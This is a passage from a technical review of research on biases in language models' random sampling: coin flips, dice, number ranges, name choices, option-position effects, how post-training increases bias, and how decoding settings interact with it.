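Even then, the result would be weak evidence of uniformity. Suppose a model picks evenly from 1,000 PINs and never gives the other 9,000. Its total variation distance from uniform is 0.9, but in 50 draws it would produce only about 1.2 repeated pairs on average and score about 0.99. The test can detect a model that repeats itself constantly, as Claude did, but it cannot distinguish a uniform model from one that ignores nine tenths of the options.

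Fifty draws could still reveal a lean if the researcher asked a narrower question. For example, the PINs from 1900 to 2099 look like years and make up 2 percent of all PINs, so a fair sampler should produce about one in 50 draws. Ten such PINs would be strong evidence of a lean towards years. Counting the digits in each position separately would also help, because a digit has only ten possible values.

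*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* collects 1,000 strings of 16 random characters from each model and counts the individual characters. There are so many possible strings that even a badly biased model might never repeat one, so a score based on whole strings could look perfect. The character counts reveal the bias. Each of the 95 allowed characters should have appeared about 168 times per model, but #, @ and the digits were among those that appeared far too often. Because the models produced 16 characters at a time, the result does not show what a model would give if asked for a single character.

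### Coin flips from 2024 to 2026

The best-known coin result comes from *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024), which asked several chat models to "Flip a coin" or "Flip a fair coin" at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Llama 3 gave heads in all 660 flips at temperatures up to 1.0. The other models also gave too many heads. People similarly tend to start with heads when they make up a sequence.

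Neither prompt names the two sides, so a preference for the first option in the prompt cannot explain the result. Temperature partly explains how strong the bias is, since ten of the eleven settings up to 1.0 were low enough to exaggerate it.

The form of the prompt also mattered. In a separate test, Van Koevering and Kleinberg ended the prompt with "Result:" and measured the probability of the next word. Llama 3 gave heads a probability of 0.63, far too low to produce 660 heads in a row, while GPT-4 gave it a probability of essentially 1. The main experiment used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but some later experiments used a much smaller version, so the prompt may not be the only difference.

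These models are now several generations old, and newer ones do not all lean towards heads. When Zheng and colleagues tested coin flips in English, GPT 5.1 and Gemini leaned towards heads, Claude gave only tails, and Grok, Kimi and Qwen leaned mildly towards tails.

Jang, Kim and Lee used larger samples in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, with 200 independent calls for each task at a temperature of 1.0. Their main model was GPT-4o, and they repeated the tests on five others.

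| Model | Distance from a fair coin | Distance from uniform, 1 to 5 | Favourite from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.475 | 0.743 | 42 (78%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.295 | 73 (11%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.055 | 0.600 | 42 (91%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.735 | 53 (89%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.455 | 0.630 | 1 (33%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 47 (100%) |

The distances are total variation distances. The worst possible values are 0.5 for the coin and 0.8 for the range 1 to 5, and Claude reached both. A perfect sampler would average 0.03 for the coin and 0.06 for the range.

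There is no good evidence that Gemini's coin flips were biased, since a fair coin would miss an even split by at least as much in about one run in seven. Yet the same model gave 42 in nine out of ten calls when asked for a number from 1 to 100. Fair coin flips are therefore poor evidence that a model can choose fairly among more options. GPT-5.4 spread its numbers most evenly of the six models, but its coin flips were clearly biased.

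Zheng and colleagues report that models with higher scores from human voters tend to be less random. Their evidence comes from seven models, each from a different company, that differ in many ways besides ability. But in the results from Jang and colleagues, OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.4, was less biased than its older one, GPT-4o, on all three tasks.

In a separate set of requests, Jang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o gave heads in 85 percent of coin flips, 7 in 97 percent of draws from 1 to 10, and G in 47 percent of draws from the alphabet. For decimals between 0 and 1, its answers averaged 0.55, and all 200 lay between 0.27 and 0.76. A fair sampler would put about half of its answers outside that interval, so the model also avoided extremes when choosing from a continuous range.

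The follow-up test does not support the idea that the model's letter choices follow its number choices, with G chosen because it is the seventh letter. When the prompt ruled out 7, the model switched to 3 in 71 percent of calls. When the prompt ruled out G, the most common replacement was K, the eleventh letter, at 16 percent, rather than C, the third.

### Dice

Dice have received much less attention than coins. Mihalik's *Picking a Random Number* describes an informal benchmark that asks models for a random number between 1 and 6. Every major lab in the benchmark had at least one model that always gave 4, and 4 was the most common answer from all the other models, usually making up more than half of their answers. Mihalik does not give the number of calls per model, which matters because a model that gives 4 only 80 percent of the time would still give ten 4s in a row about once in nine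 attempts.

One reasoning trace from Kimi K2.5 shows how a model can consider every option without becoming less predictable. The model proposed 4, 3, 2, 5, 1, 6 and 3 in turn, then answered 4.

In the closest test with a stated sample size, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 5 in 200 calls, and it gave 3 about 94 percent of the time. This fits Mihalik's result reasonably well, since 3 is the middle of that range and 4 is just above the middle of a die. The most common answer from 1 to 10, which is 7, and the average decimal, 0.55, are also above the middle. But GPT-4o's most common answer from 1 to 100 was 42, which is below the middle, so "slightly above the middle" is at best a rough description of the pattern.

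Models may also answer differently when asked for a number from 1 to 6 than when asked to roll a die. In janus's dice test, for example, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models for 20 die rolls, but only as odd or even, so their results don't show which faces the models chose. A good test would compare the two wordings on one model, with a few hundred independent calls for each.

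### Separating the word from its position

Running a coin prompt in both orders shows how much of a lean belongs to the word and how much to its position. Let a be the share of heads when heads comes first and b the share when it comes second:

word lean = (a + b) / 2 − ½

position lean = (a − b) / 2

Suppose a model gives heads 90 percent of the time when heads comes first and 30 percent when it comes second. The word lean is 0.10 towards heads, and the position lean is 0.30 towards the first option. Most of the apparent preference for heads when it comes first is therefore due to the order. Both leans are averages, and the effect of position can depend on the word, as Lovering and colleagues found with colours.

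The same method works for labels. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs, has models answer A or B about a coin flip, with A standing for heads in some prompts and tails in others. This separates a bias toward the letter A from a bias toward heads, because a model biased toward heads will change its letter when the labels are swapped. The main experiments use a coin of unknown bias, so they have no fixed 50–50 target, but the design would also suit a fair coin. Tests that attach a consequence to each side of a coin depend on the same kind of swap.

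Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities instead of the labels. When told to give A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, GPT-4o gave A in all 200 calls. When the probabilities were reversed, it gave B in all 200. The model therefore chose whichever option the prompt made more likely, regardless of its label. With no probabilities in the prompt, it gave A every time. A fixed preference for A could therefore have stayed hidden until the prompt favoured neither option, as in a fair draw.

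Position has a stronger effect in longer lists. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, models had to sample evenly from left, right, up, down and fire, in that order. They favoured "up", the third option. When the order was up, down, left, right and fire, they favoured "left" and "right", which were now third and fourth. A preference for the later middle positions, rather than for the word "up", can explain both results.

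The same paper describes a security agent that must pick one of four servers, A to D, to inspect. The prompt says that each should have an equal chance, so that an attacker cannot exploit a pattern. Over 1,024 independent calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose A 0.2 percent of the time, B 29.7 percent, C 70.0 percent and D 0.1 percent. An attacker who noticed could target D and avoid inspection 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if the draw were fair. When Gemini models wrote multiple-choice questions, they also tended to put the correct answer at C.

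This looks very much like the avoidance of endpoints on number ranges, but the letters always appeared in alphabetical order, so the server test can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter. Only the reordered list of directions does that.

Zheng and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with geometric shapes, Greek letters or random tags, but none of these made the models choose evenly. In a card-drawing task, Claude chose the square every time. In one task with Greek letters, Claude chose γ 86 percent of the time and Grok chose it 72 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute the γ result to how often the letter appears in scientific writing. But γ is the third Greek letter, and most of the models also preferred C when all four options were blank. A preference for the third position would explain both results, and shuffling the Greek letters would test this.

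The results with random tags are hard to explain by frequency. In a task about an imagined clock face, Claude gave 84 percent of its answers to "tag_9lifub", a string that has presumably never appeared in ordinary writing. The bias must come from something else, such as the tag's position, the option it stood for, or the pieces the model splits it into.

Zheng and colleagues showed models pictures of arrows in three layouts (a cross, four quadrants and a row) and asked for a random arrow. In all three layouts, in English and Chinese, the models mostly favoured arrows pointing right or up, although some sometimes preferred left. Direction mattered more than layout, the reverse of the result for the written list. Results for a three-by-three grid were less consistent. Only two of the six results described in detail peak in the centre cell, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that models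 prefer the centre. Claude chose the middle-right cell in 49 of 50 English calls and the top-left cell, the only black one, in 35 of 50 Chinese calls.

### Names

A fair or weighted draw from a supplied list of names has an exact target. If the prompt gives Maria 60 of the 100 tickets in a raffle, she should win 60 percent of the time. As with coins, the order of the names has to vary between calls.

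Few studies appear to have language models draw people's names at random from a supplied list. Most work on names uses less definite tasks, and the best evidence on supplied lists comes from letters, colours and directions.

The prompt "Give me a name" has no agreed target distribution. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) notes that the user might want a uniform draw from all names, or one that matches how often parents give each name to their children. These two distributions differ greatly, since a common name may belong to thousands of times as many people as a rare one.

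Some results are so extreme that the choice of target hardly matters. Meta's Llama 2 gave the name Aurora about 100 times as often as it occurs among real babies. Google's Gemma gave Anya 40 percent of the time, although the name did not appear in the researchers' sample of real names and no sensible target would give a single name that large a share. For smaller biases, the choice of target affects the size and can change the direction. For example, a model that gave a popular name in 1 percent of its answers might be giving it too rarely compared with birth records but far too often compared with a uniform draw.

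In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) use a test that comes closer to having a known target. They gave six models sentences with a blank and a choice of two first names, and collected 300,000 responses. They balanced the pairs so that they could study age and gender separately. The models were less likely to choose stereotypically male names. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race.

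The task is to complete a sentence, not to make a fair draw, although an even split is a natural benchmark for such pairs. A model that predicts text well should favor one name if writers tend to use it more often in that kind of sentence. The preferences also varied greatly from sentence to sentence. The results therefore show that names affect the choice, but not how far each model is from following an instruction to choose at random.

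The right distribution of names is even less clear in fiction, because authors don't have to match birth records. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) nevertheless compares the names in model-written stories with official name records for English, Spanish, French and German. Some favourite names recurred across languages, such as Elias in a Gemini Flash-Lite model's stories, while others were frequent in only one, such as Tiber in a Gemma model's. Some preferences for numbers and coin sides also hold across languages, while others depend on the language.

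*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measures agreement between models instead of comparing their answers with a target. Parikh ran 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each on 105 models. When the prompt was to pick a word, 46 percent of responses were "serendipity". For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of responses.

His score for a model is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of all the other models' answers that match the model's own. An answer that makes up half of the others' replies scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a thousandth scores about 10 bits. Low scores indicate conformity, not error. "Name a tree" does not ask for a random tree, so a model that always says "oak" has done what the user asked.

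Parikh's census shows that models from many companies can favour the same answer even when thousands of answers would do. Models agreed less on numbers from 1 to 100 in the study by Jang and colleagues, where six models favoured five different numbers. In the census, models that did not give the most common word mostly gave the same alternative, much as GPT-4o switched to 37 when it could not give 42.

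## Base and instruction-tuned checkpoints compared

Almost all the models in the tests above had already been post-trained, so those tests can't show when the biases arose. Comparing a base checkpoint with the tuned checkpoint built from it shows which biases were present before post-training. Ansari compared 15 such pairs of open models, and in every pair the tuned checkpoint's random numbers were further from uniform. The base checkpoints already favoured 3 and 7 on short ranges and gave the first and last numbers too rarely, and post-training made both biases much stronger. Only the tuned checkpoints avoided round numbers.

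### Computing the probabilities without sampling

Ansari prompted each model for a random integer between 1 and N, with only the number in the reply, and set N to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. Ansari then used a four-step calculation to get the probability of each answer from the model's next-token probabilities, instead of counting sampled replies.

1. Score each spelling of an integer. Most tokenizers treat "17" and "17" with a space in front as different tokens, so Ansari scored both. The score is the product of the spelling's token probabilities.
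2. Multiply the score by the probability that the model stops straight afterwards, either by ending its reply or by starting a new line.
3. Add the results for the two spellings. The sum, P(n), is the probability that the model's complete answer is n.
4. Divide P(n) by the total for all the integers from 1 to N. Ansari calls this total the valid mass.

In symbols, the first three steps are

P(n) = Σ_v [ Π_i P(v_i | prompt, v_1 … v_{i−1}) ] × P(stop | prompt, v)

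where v is a spelling of n and v_i is its i-th token.

The stopping probability matters because some numbers begin with other numbers. Suppose a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, and a model starts its answer with the digit 1 half the time. After the 1, it stops with probability 0.02 and writes a 7 with probability 0.6, and after "17" it always stops. The probability of the answer 1 is then 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, and the probability of 17 is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30. Without the stopping factor, 1 would score 0.5, because its score would include every answer from 10 to 19, and it would look like the most common answer even though the model gives it only 1% of the time.

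Step 4 converts the results into shares of the valid answers. If the total for all valid integers in this example were 0.80, the final share of 17 would be 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. This total, the valid mass, also shows how often the model gives a bare number. In the ordinary chat format, Qwen3-0.6B tended to open with words such as "Sure", and its valid mass on the range 1 to 30 was only 0.21. Ansari excluded any condition with a valid mass below 0.10.

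To compare the checkpoints fairly, Ansari set up the prompts so that both kinds would generate the number first. The base checkpoints received two worked questions and answers, then a third question followed by "A:". The tuned checkpoints received the request in their usual chat format, with the reply already started as "Answer: ".

These results contain no sampling noise, but they can be wrong in other ways. The method leaves out unusual spellings, such as a 1 followed by a 7 in a tokenizer that has a single token for 17. It also counts a line break as the end of the answer, even if the model would have continued. Ansari checked the method against sampling for only one model and setting, drawing 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.7. The most likely answer was 15 by both methods, and the total variation distance was 0.708 by calculation and 0.728 by sampling. Only about 720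 of the replies were valid, and a gap of 0.02 is unremarkable in a sample of that size.

### All 15 pairs become less uniform

The table shows seven of the 15 pairs on the range 1 to 30, at a temperature of 1.0. The largest possible distance on this range is 0.967.

| Model | Base distance | Tuned distance | Base favourite | Tuned favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
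| Gemma-3-1B | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

Instruction tuning changed Google's Gemma-3-4B the most and Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B the least, although their base checkpoints were about equally close to uniform. After tuning, both favoured 17, but Gemma gave it a probability of 0.9996 and SmolLM2 only 0.07. A base checkpoint's closeness to uniform is therefore a poor predictor of the tuned checkpoint's.

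Comparing each tuned model with its own base matters because base models from different families vary widely in how close their outputs are to uniform. The tuned SmolLM2 was closer to uniform than the base Qwen2.5-1.5B, so someone comparing only those two would conclude that tuning makes models more random.

If tuning were equally likely to move a model in either direction, the chance of all 15 pairs moving the same way would be about 1 in 16,000. That figure overstates the evidence, since eight of the pairs come from Alibaba's Qwen family and probably share much of their training. But all five families in the comparison moved the same way, as did Gemma-2-2B, which Ansari excluded because its tuned checkpoint rarely answered with only a number.

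The difference in prompts is a more serious concern. Only the base checkpoints' prompts included worked examples in which different questions had different answers. Those examples might have made the base checkpoints' answers more varied.

An experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* removes this difference. Jang and colleagues subtracted a base checkpoint's weights from its tuned checkpoint's weights, which gives the change that tuning made. They then added a fraction of this change back to the base:

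weights = base + α × (tuned − base)

The model is the base checkpoint at α = 0 and the tuned checkpoint at α = 1. All versions received the same prompt, with three worked examples. The tasks were a fair coin flip, a uniform draw from 1 to 5, and three draws with unequal target probabilities.

| α | Qwen2.5-7B, mean distance | OLMo-2-7B, mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.236 |
| 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.234 |
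| 0.5 | 0.291 | 0.254 |
| 0.75 | 0.379 | 0.274 |
| 1 | 0.459 | 0.317 |
| 1.25 | 0.519 | 0.410 |

The bias grew with the size of the change and kept growing when Jang and colleagues exaggerated that change. In its normal chat format, the tuned Qwen model had a distance of 0.540. The gap between it and the base model was about 0.34, and about 0.26 of that remained when both models saw the same prompt. The weights therefore account for most of Qwen's increase, and the chat format may account for some of the rest. For OLMo-2, made by the Allen Institute for AI, the format made almost no difference.

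### Endpoints and round numbers

Ansari's signed contrasts show which numbers lost probability. In this table, 1 means no preference, and each figure is a median across models.

| Contrast | Base, 1 to 30 | Tuned, 1 to 30 | Base, 1 to 100 | Tuned, 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.32 | below 0.0001 | 0.36 | below 0.0001 |
| Last number | 0.30 | below 0.0001 | 0.41 | below 0.0001 |
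| Multiples of 10 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Odd against even | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 2.09 |

The endpoint rows compare the endpoints with the average interior number. The two sets of round numbers exclude the endpoints. The last row compares the average odd number with the average even number after removing the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and the model's favourite.

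The base checkpoints already avoided the endpoints, giving 1 and N at roughly a third to a half of the normal rate on the longer ranges and at 60 percent of it on 1 to 5. The worked examples may have contributed, since their answers, 4 for a range of 1 to 7 and 9 for 1 to 12, were not endpoints. The tuned checkpoints were given no examples and still avoided the endpoints almost completely.

An overwhelming favourite also lowers the endpoint ratio, but it doesn't fully explain the results for the range 1 to 5. The median distance for tuned checkpoints there was 0.68, so a typical tuned checkpoint gives its favourite a probability of at most 0.88 and leaves at least 12 percent for the other four numbers. The endpoints get almost none of that, so nearly all of it must go to the two remaining interior numbers.

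On longer ranges, the contrast does not show whether models avoid only 1 and N or a wider band near each end. The seven-language study found such bands on 1 to 100, so models may avoid the endpoints as part of a wider preference for the interior. They did not generally avoid the exact middle. The midpoint 3 was usually the most likely choice on 1 to 5, and numbers near the midpoint of the longer ranges were mostly at least as likely as other interior numbers. In tuned checkpoints on 1 to 100, 51, the number Ansari tested, ranked slightly below average.

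The frequency of round numbers changed more. Base checkpoints picked multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict and other multiples of 5 somewhat more often, while tuned checkpoints avoided both, especially multiples of 10. On the range 1 to 30, the frequency of multiples of 10 fell from 1.12 times the chance rate to 0.06 times.

Some of that drop would occur without any aversion to round numbers. A tuned model that split its answers evenly between five numbers picked at random from 2 to 29 would miss both 10 and 20 about two times in three, so the median ratio across many such models would be zero. On 1 to 100, it would miss all nine interior multiples of 10 about 61 percent of the time. Ansari removed each model's favourite before comparing odd and even numbers, but reports no such control for round numbers.

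The avoidance of multiples of 10 still seems real, judging by the favourite numbers. On 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 50 among base checkpoints, but 42, 73, 47 and 53 led after tuning. On 1 to 20, tuned favourites clustered just above the middle, from 12 to 15, and 10 was the favourite in at most one of 33 test conditions. Multiples of 10 were also chosen less often than other multiples of 5 on 1 to 100, although the two sets are nearly the same size (nine numbers and ten). A ratio of 0.00 probably exaggerates the effect, but its direction is fairly well supported.

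The weaker tendency to avoid other multiples of 5 has clear exceptions. When the range was 1 to 30, the tuned checkpoint's most common answer was 15 or 25 in four of the 15 pairs.

Of these habits, round-number avoidance looks most like something post-training added, because the base checkpoints do not show it. Ansari did not look for it in post-training data, saying that developers had not published any for these models. But Jang and colleagues say that OLMo-2's full pipeline has been released, so counting the numbers in its post-training data might settle the question for at least one model.

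### Why odd and prime numbers are harder to judge

On 1 to 5, the raw preference for odd numbers only reflects the popularity of 3. On longer ranges, a model that avoids round numbers will appear to prefer odd ones, because every multiple of 10 is even. Tuned checkpoints almost never give 1, which has the opposite effect because 1 is odd. Ansari therefore removed the endpoints, all multiples of 5 and the favourite number before comparing the remaining odd and even numbers.

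With these controls, the medians for the tuned checkpoints were 1.64 on 1 to 20, 1.24 on 1 to 30 and 2.09 on 1 to 100. On each of the two shorter ranges, the tuned checkpoints favored odd numbers in 21 of 33 conditions and even numbers in 12, a split that chance could easily produce. On 1 to 100, they favored odd numbers in 27 of 33. The base checkpoints also favored odd numbers on 1 to 100 in all 16 conditions, though their median was only 1.16.

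A few popular numbers account for much of the tuned models' lean towards odd numbers between 1 and 100. When Ansari removed the top two numbers instead of one, the tuned median fell from 2.09 to 1.47, and with the top three removed it fell to 1.20. That is close to the base median of 1.16, although the base median also drops, to 1.06, under these stricter controls. Tuned models probably do lean towards odd numbers in this range, but the effect is small outside the most popular numbers.

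These data cannot establish a preference for primes. The comparison has to leave out even numbers and multiples of 5, or it would measure those effects again. On 1 to 30, the only non-primes left in the comparison are 9, 21 and 27, which are all multiples of 3. Tuned checkpoints gave the average prime 2.10 times the probability of these three numbers, but either a preference for primes or an avoidance of multiples of 3 would produce this result. Avoidance is a serious possibility because the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka proposed that people avoid multiples of 3 when they choose a number.

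The range 1 to 100 has 16 suitable non-primes, and 13 of them are multiples of 3. The other three, 49, 77 and 91, are too few to support a conclusion, especially as 77 may look too patterned to seem random. Ansari suggests testing 1 to 1,000, which contains many more non-primes that are not multiples of 2, 3 or 5.

### Shared habits, different favourites

Tuned models avoid similar kinds of numbers, but their favourite numbers often differ. The table shows the most common favourite for each range and how many conditions shared it. The 33 tuned conditions come from only 17 models, because Ansari tested most of them both with and without the "Answer: " opening.

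| Range | Most common base favourite | Most common tuned favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 (13 of 16) | 3 (30 of 33) |
| 1 to 10 | 7 (11 of 16) | 7 (28 of 33) |
| 1 to 20 | 15 (5 of 16) | 14 (12 of 33) |
| 1 to 30 | 17 (6 of 16) | 17 (14 of 33) |
| 1 to 100 | 50 (4 of 16) | 42 (13 of 33) |

On the two shortest ranges, most base checkpoints already had the same favourite as the tuned ones, so post-training strengthened an existing preference. On ranges that went above 10, no number was the favourite in even half of the tuned conditions. Models also did not choose a fixed proportion of the range, since the most common tuned favourite was 7 on 1 to 10 but 42 on 1 to 100.

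People often cite 17 as a typical "random" number, so it is a good test of whether post-training teaches models one particular answer. When models picked a number from 1 to 30, the probability of 17 was higher after post-training in ten pairs of base and instruction-tuned checkpoints and lower in five. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30 percent of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, the probability of 17 rose from 0.92 times the uniform probability to almost 30 times, the maximum possible. In Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 5.34 times to 0.01 times, and the tuned model gave 15 almost every time. Even within the Gemma 3 family, the 4B model settled on 17 and the 1B model on 15.

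Only three of the 15 pairs of base and tuned checkpoints had the same favourite number when picking from 1 to 30. Ansari concludes that the base checkpoint's favourite does not predict the tuned checkpoint's.

That conclusion may depend on having tested each base checkpoint with only one prompt. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute trained further. They used 15 random-choice tasks, such as picking a digit, a die roll or a multiple of 10, and began the answer with 100 openings, from a playful drum roll to a formal statement about calculations. They collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

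The base checkpoints' answers varied greatly with the opening. In the digit task, one opening produced a peak at 7 and another a strong preference for 1. After the first stage of post-training, the answers nearly always followed one distribution regardless of the opening, and it closely resembled the base checkpoint's distribution for one of the 100 openings. Samanta and colleagues call this the seed distribution and compare it to the seed from which a crystal grows.

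However, they identified the seed by finding the base distribution closest to the tuned ones. With 100 varied candidates, at least one might be fairly close whatever the tuned model prefers. The result suggests that post-training selects from behaviour the base checkpoint can already produce, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted which distribution it would select. It therefore qualifies Ansari's conclusion without overturning it.

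### Which stage of post-training adds the bias

Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning.

West and Potts asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four models tuned from it for a number from 0 to 10, testing each at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tuned models were Meta's own version, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO, and one with the full Tulu 3 recipe, which combines both methods with reinforcement learning.

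The base model's most common answer was 7, by a small margin. All four recipes made that preference much stronger. The tuned versions' chi-squared scores were at least about ten times the base model's, and the scores are comparable because every model gave the same number of answers. Supervised fine-tuning had the smallest effect and Meta's recipe had the largest. Every 70-billion-parameter version was further from uniform than its smaller counterpart.

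Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2 at each stage of training, using the same five tasks as in their weight experiment. The mean distance was 0.236 for the base checkpoint, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each added about 0.09, and reinforcement learning added about 0.03. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show what DPO or reinforcement learning would do alone.

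Parikh also examined the stages of three open training pipelines, but measured how closely a model's one-word answers matched those of other models. Supervised fine-tuning moved answers the most towards the common ones, and later stages changed little. This is compatible with the OLMo-2 figures, because a model can adopt a popular answer during supervised fine-tuning and then give it more consistently after DPO, which would increase its distance from the target without changing its most frequent answer. Samanta and colleagues similarly found that supervised fine-tuning fixed the main peaks and later stages mostly moved more probability onto them. The range 1 to 500 was an exception.

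Mistral 7B became more biased after tuning, with its mean distance rising from 0.20 to 0.45. Its developer describes only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning from human feedback can't be necessary for the effect. Extra training alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause it either. Qwen2.5-Coder comes from the same base as Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction data, but its mean distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

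Tuning also increased the distance for a fair coin, from 0.05 to 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.11 to 0.34 for Mistral. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same side, so its distance was 0.50, the maximum. In one clear exception among the other tasks, tuning reduced Llama's distance from 0.15 to 0.02 when it had to give A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent.

### Repeated numbers in lists of ten

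West and Potts also asked the same models for lists of ten random integers from 0 to 10. The table shows their chi-squared scores, where a fair sampler would average 10.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Full Tulu 3 recipe | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Meta's recipe | 115.1 | 43.6 |

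All the models were closer to uniform in lists than in single draws, and three of the four large tuned models scored better than their base models. These scores overstate how random the tuned models are, because they hardly ever repeated a number within a list. The most common number of repeats was zero for all the tuned models, but three for both base models and for a real random number generator.

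Random draws produce many repeats. In ten fair draws from eleven numbers, an average of about 3.2 repeat an earlier number, and only about one list in 650 has no repeats. A list without repeats uses ten of the eleven numbers once each, so its counts are almost perfectly even. But it is easier to predict, since anyone who has seen the first nine numbers knows that the tenth must be one of the remaining two.

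The order of the numbers was also predictable in the versions with DPO, the full Tulu 3 recipe or Meta's recipe, where the chance of each number depended strongly on its position in the list. The base models and those with only supervised fine-tuning showed little of this pattern. So a tuned model that seems to have lost its preference for 7 in a list may only have replaced it with a preference for certain orderings.

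### What decoding settings can and can't change

Post-training changes the network's probabilities, but the sampling program can change them again. One common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p. Ansari found that on the range 1 to 30, at a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 changed the distributions by a median total variation distance of only 0.035 and at most 0.082. The bias was therefore already in the network's probabilities.

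Top-p had a larger effect on Qwen3-0.6B at a lower temperature of 0.7, where it raised the probability of the model's favourite number from 0.58 to 0.80 and left only five possible numbers. On a second computer that used a different numerical format, the favourite's probability rose only to 0.68 and eleven numbers remained, because tiny rounding differences had moved some tokens across the cutoff.

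Rounding can also decide a near tie at temperature zero. Ansari's two computers produced different favourites in 8 of 125 such comparisons. A favourite found at temperature zero may therefore depend partly on the hardware.

The logit gap between options in a tuned model can be too large to correct within the allowed temperature range. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70–30 split between A and B, their logits differed by 14.75. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI allows, the odds in favor of A would still be e^(14.75/2), or about 1,600 to 1. Matching the target would take a temperature of 14.75 / ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 17. The gap was 6.50 without the instruction, so asking for a 70–30 split moved the odds further toward A.

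West and Potts raised the temperature of their 8-billion-parameter tuned models, in steps up to 3.0, until the entropy of the next token was at least as high as the base model's. The valid answers were still less uniform than the base model's, because much of the extra randomness went to tokens that weren't valid numbers.

Ansari recommends restricting the sampler to valid numbers and rescaling their probabilities. This would prevent invalid answers but leave the bias towards certain numbers in place, so Gemma-3-4B would still output 17 almost every time. An extremely high temperature could flatten the remaining probabilities, but the model would then contribute nothing to the draw. Ansari also recommends using an ordinary random number generator and passing the result to the model, which avoids the problem.

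### How far the comparison reaches

None of Ansari's models has more than 8 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models showed the same increase in bias after tuning, but current commercial systems are closed, so outsiders have no matched base checkpoints to test. Tuning probably has a similar effect on these systems, since chat models of all sizes are biased, but no paired comparison confirms it.

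All of Ansari's prompts were in English, and nearly all the results come from one wording. The specific favourites are probably the least reliable part of the findings, since rephrasing the request changed Qwen3-4B's favourite in Huang and Liu's test. Ansari also switched off the reasoning that Qwen3 models normally write before answering, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

Base and tuned checkpoints were given different prompts, which affects some findings more than others. The weight experiment by Jang and colleagues used identical prompts and supports the general increase in bias, but it did not measure endpoints or round numbers. Repeating it on the range 1 to 100 would show whether round-number avoidance also grows with the change in weights or depends on the chat format.

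## Long sequences, unequal targets and attempts at correction

Most of the tests so far asked for an even split. Hopkins, Renda and Carbin ran one of the earliest in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (2023). Misaki and Akiba write in *String Seed of Thought* (2025) that the open models in that test produced distributions that were far from uniform and varied greatly with the prompt.

An unequal target, such as 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, is a stronger test because it separates three kinds of behaviour. A model with a fixed lean gives 1 as often as it did before, whatever the instruction. A model that follows the instruction gives 1 in 30 percent of calls. A model that jumps to the likelier option gives 0 every time. To see why a fair target can't separate them, write p for the requested share of 1s and r for the share the model gives, and suppose that

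ln(r / (1 − r)) = b + k × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here b is the lean and k is how strongly the answers respond to the target. A faithful model has b = 0 and k = 1, a model with a fixed lean has k = 0, and a model that jumps has a very large k. At p = 0.5 the last term is zero whatever k is, so a fair-coin test measures only b.

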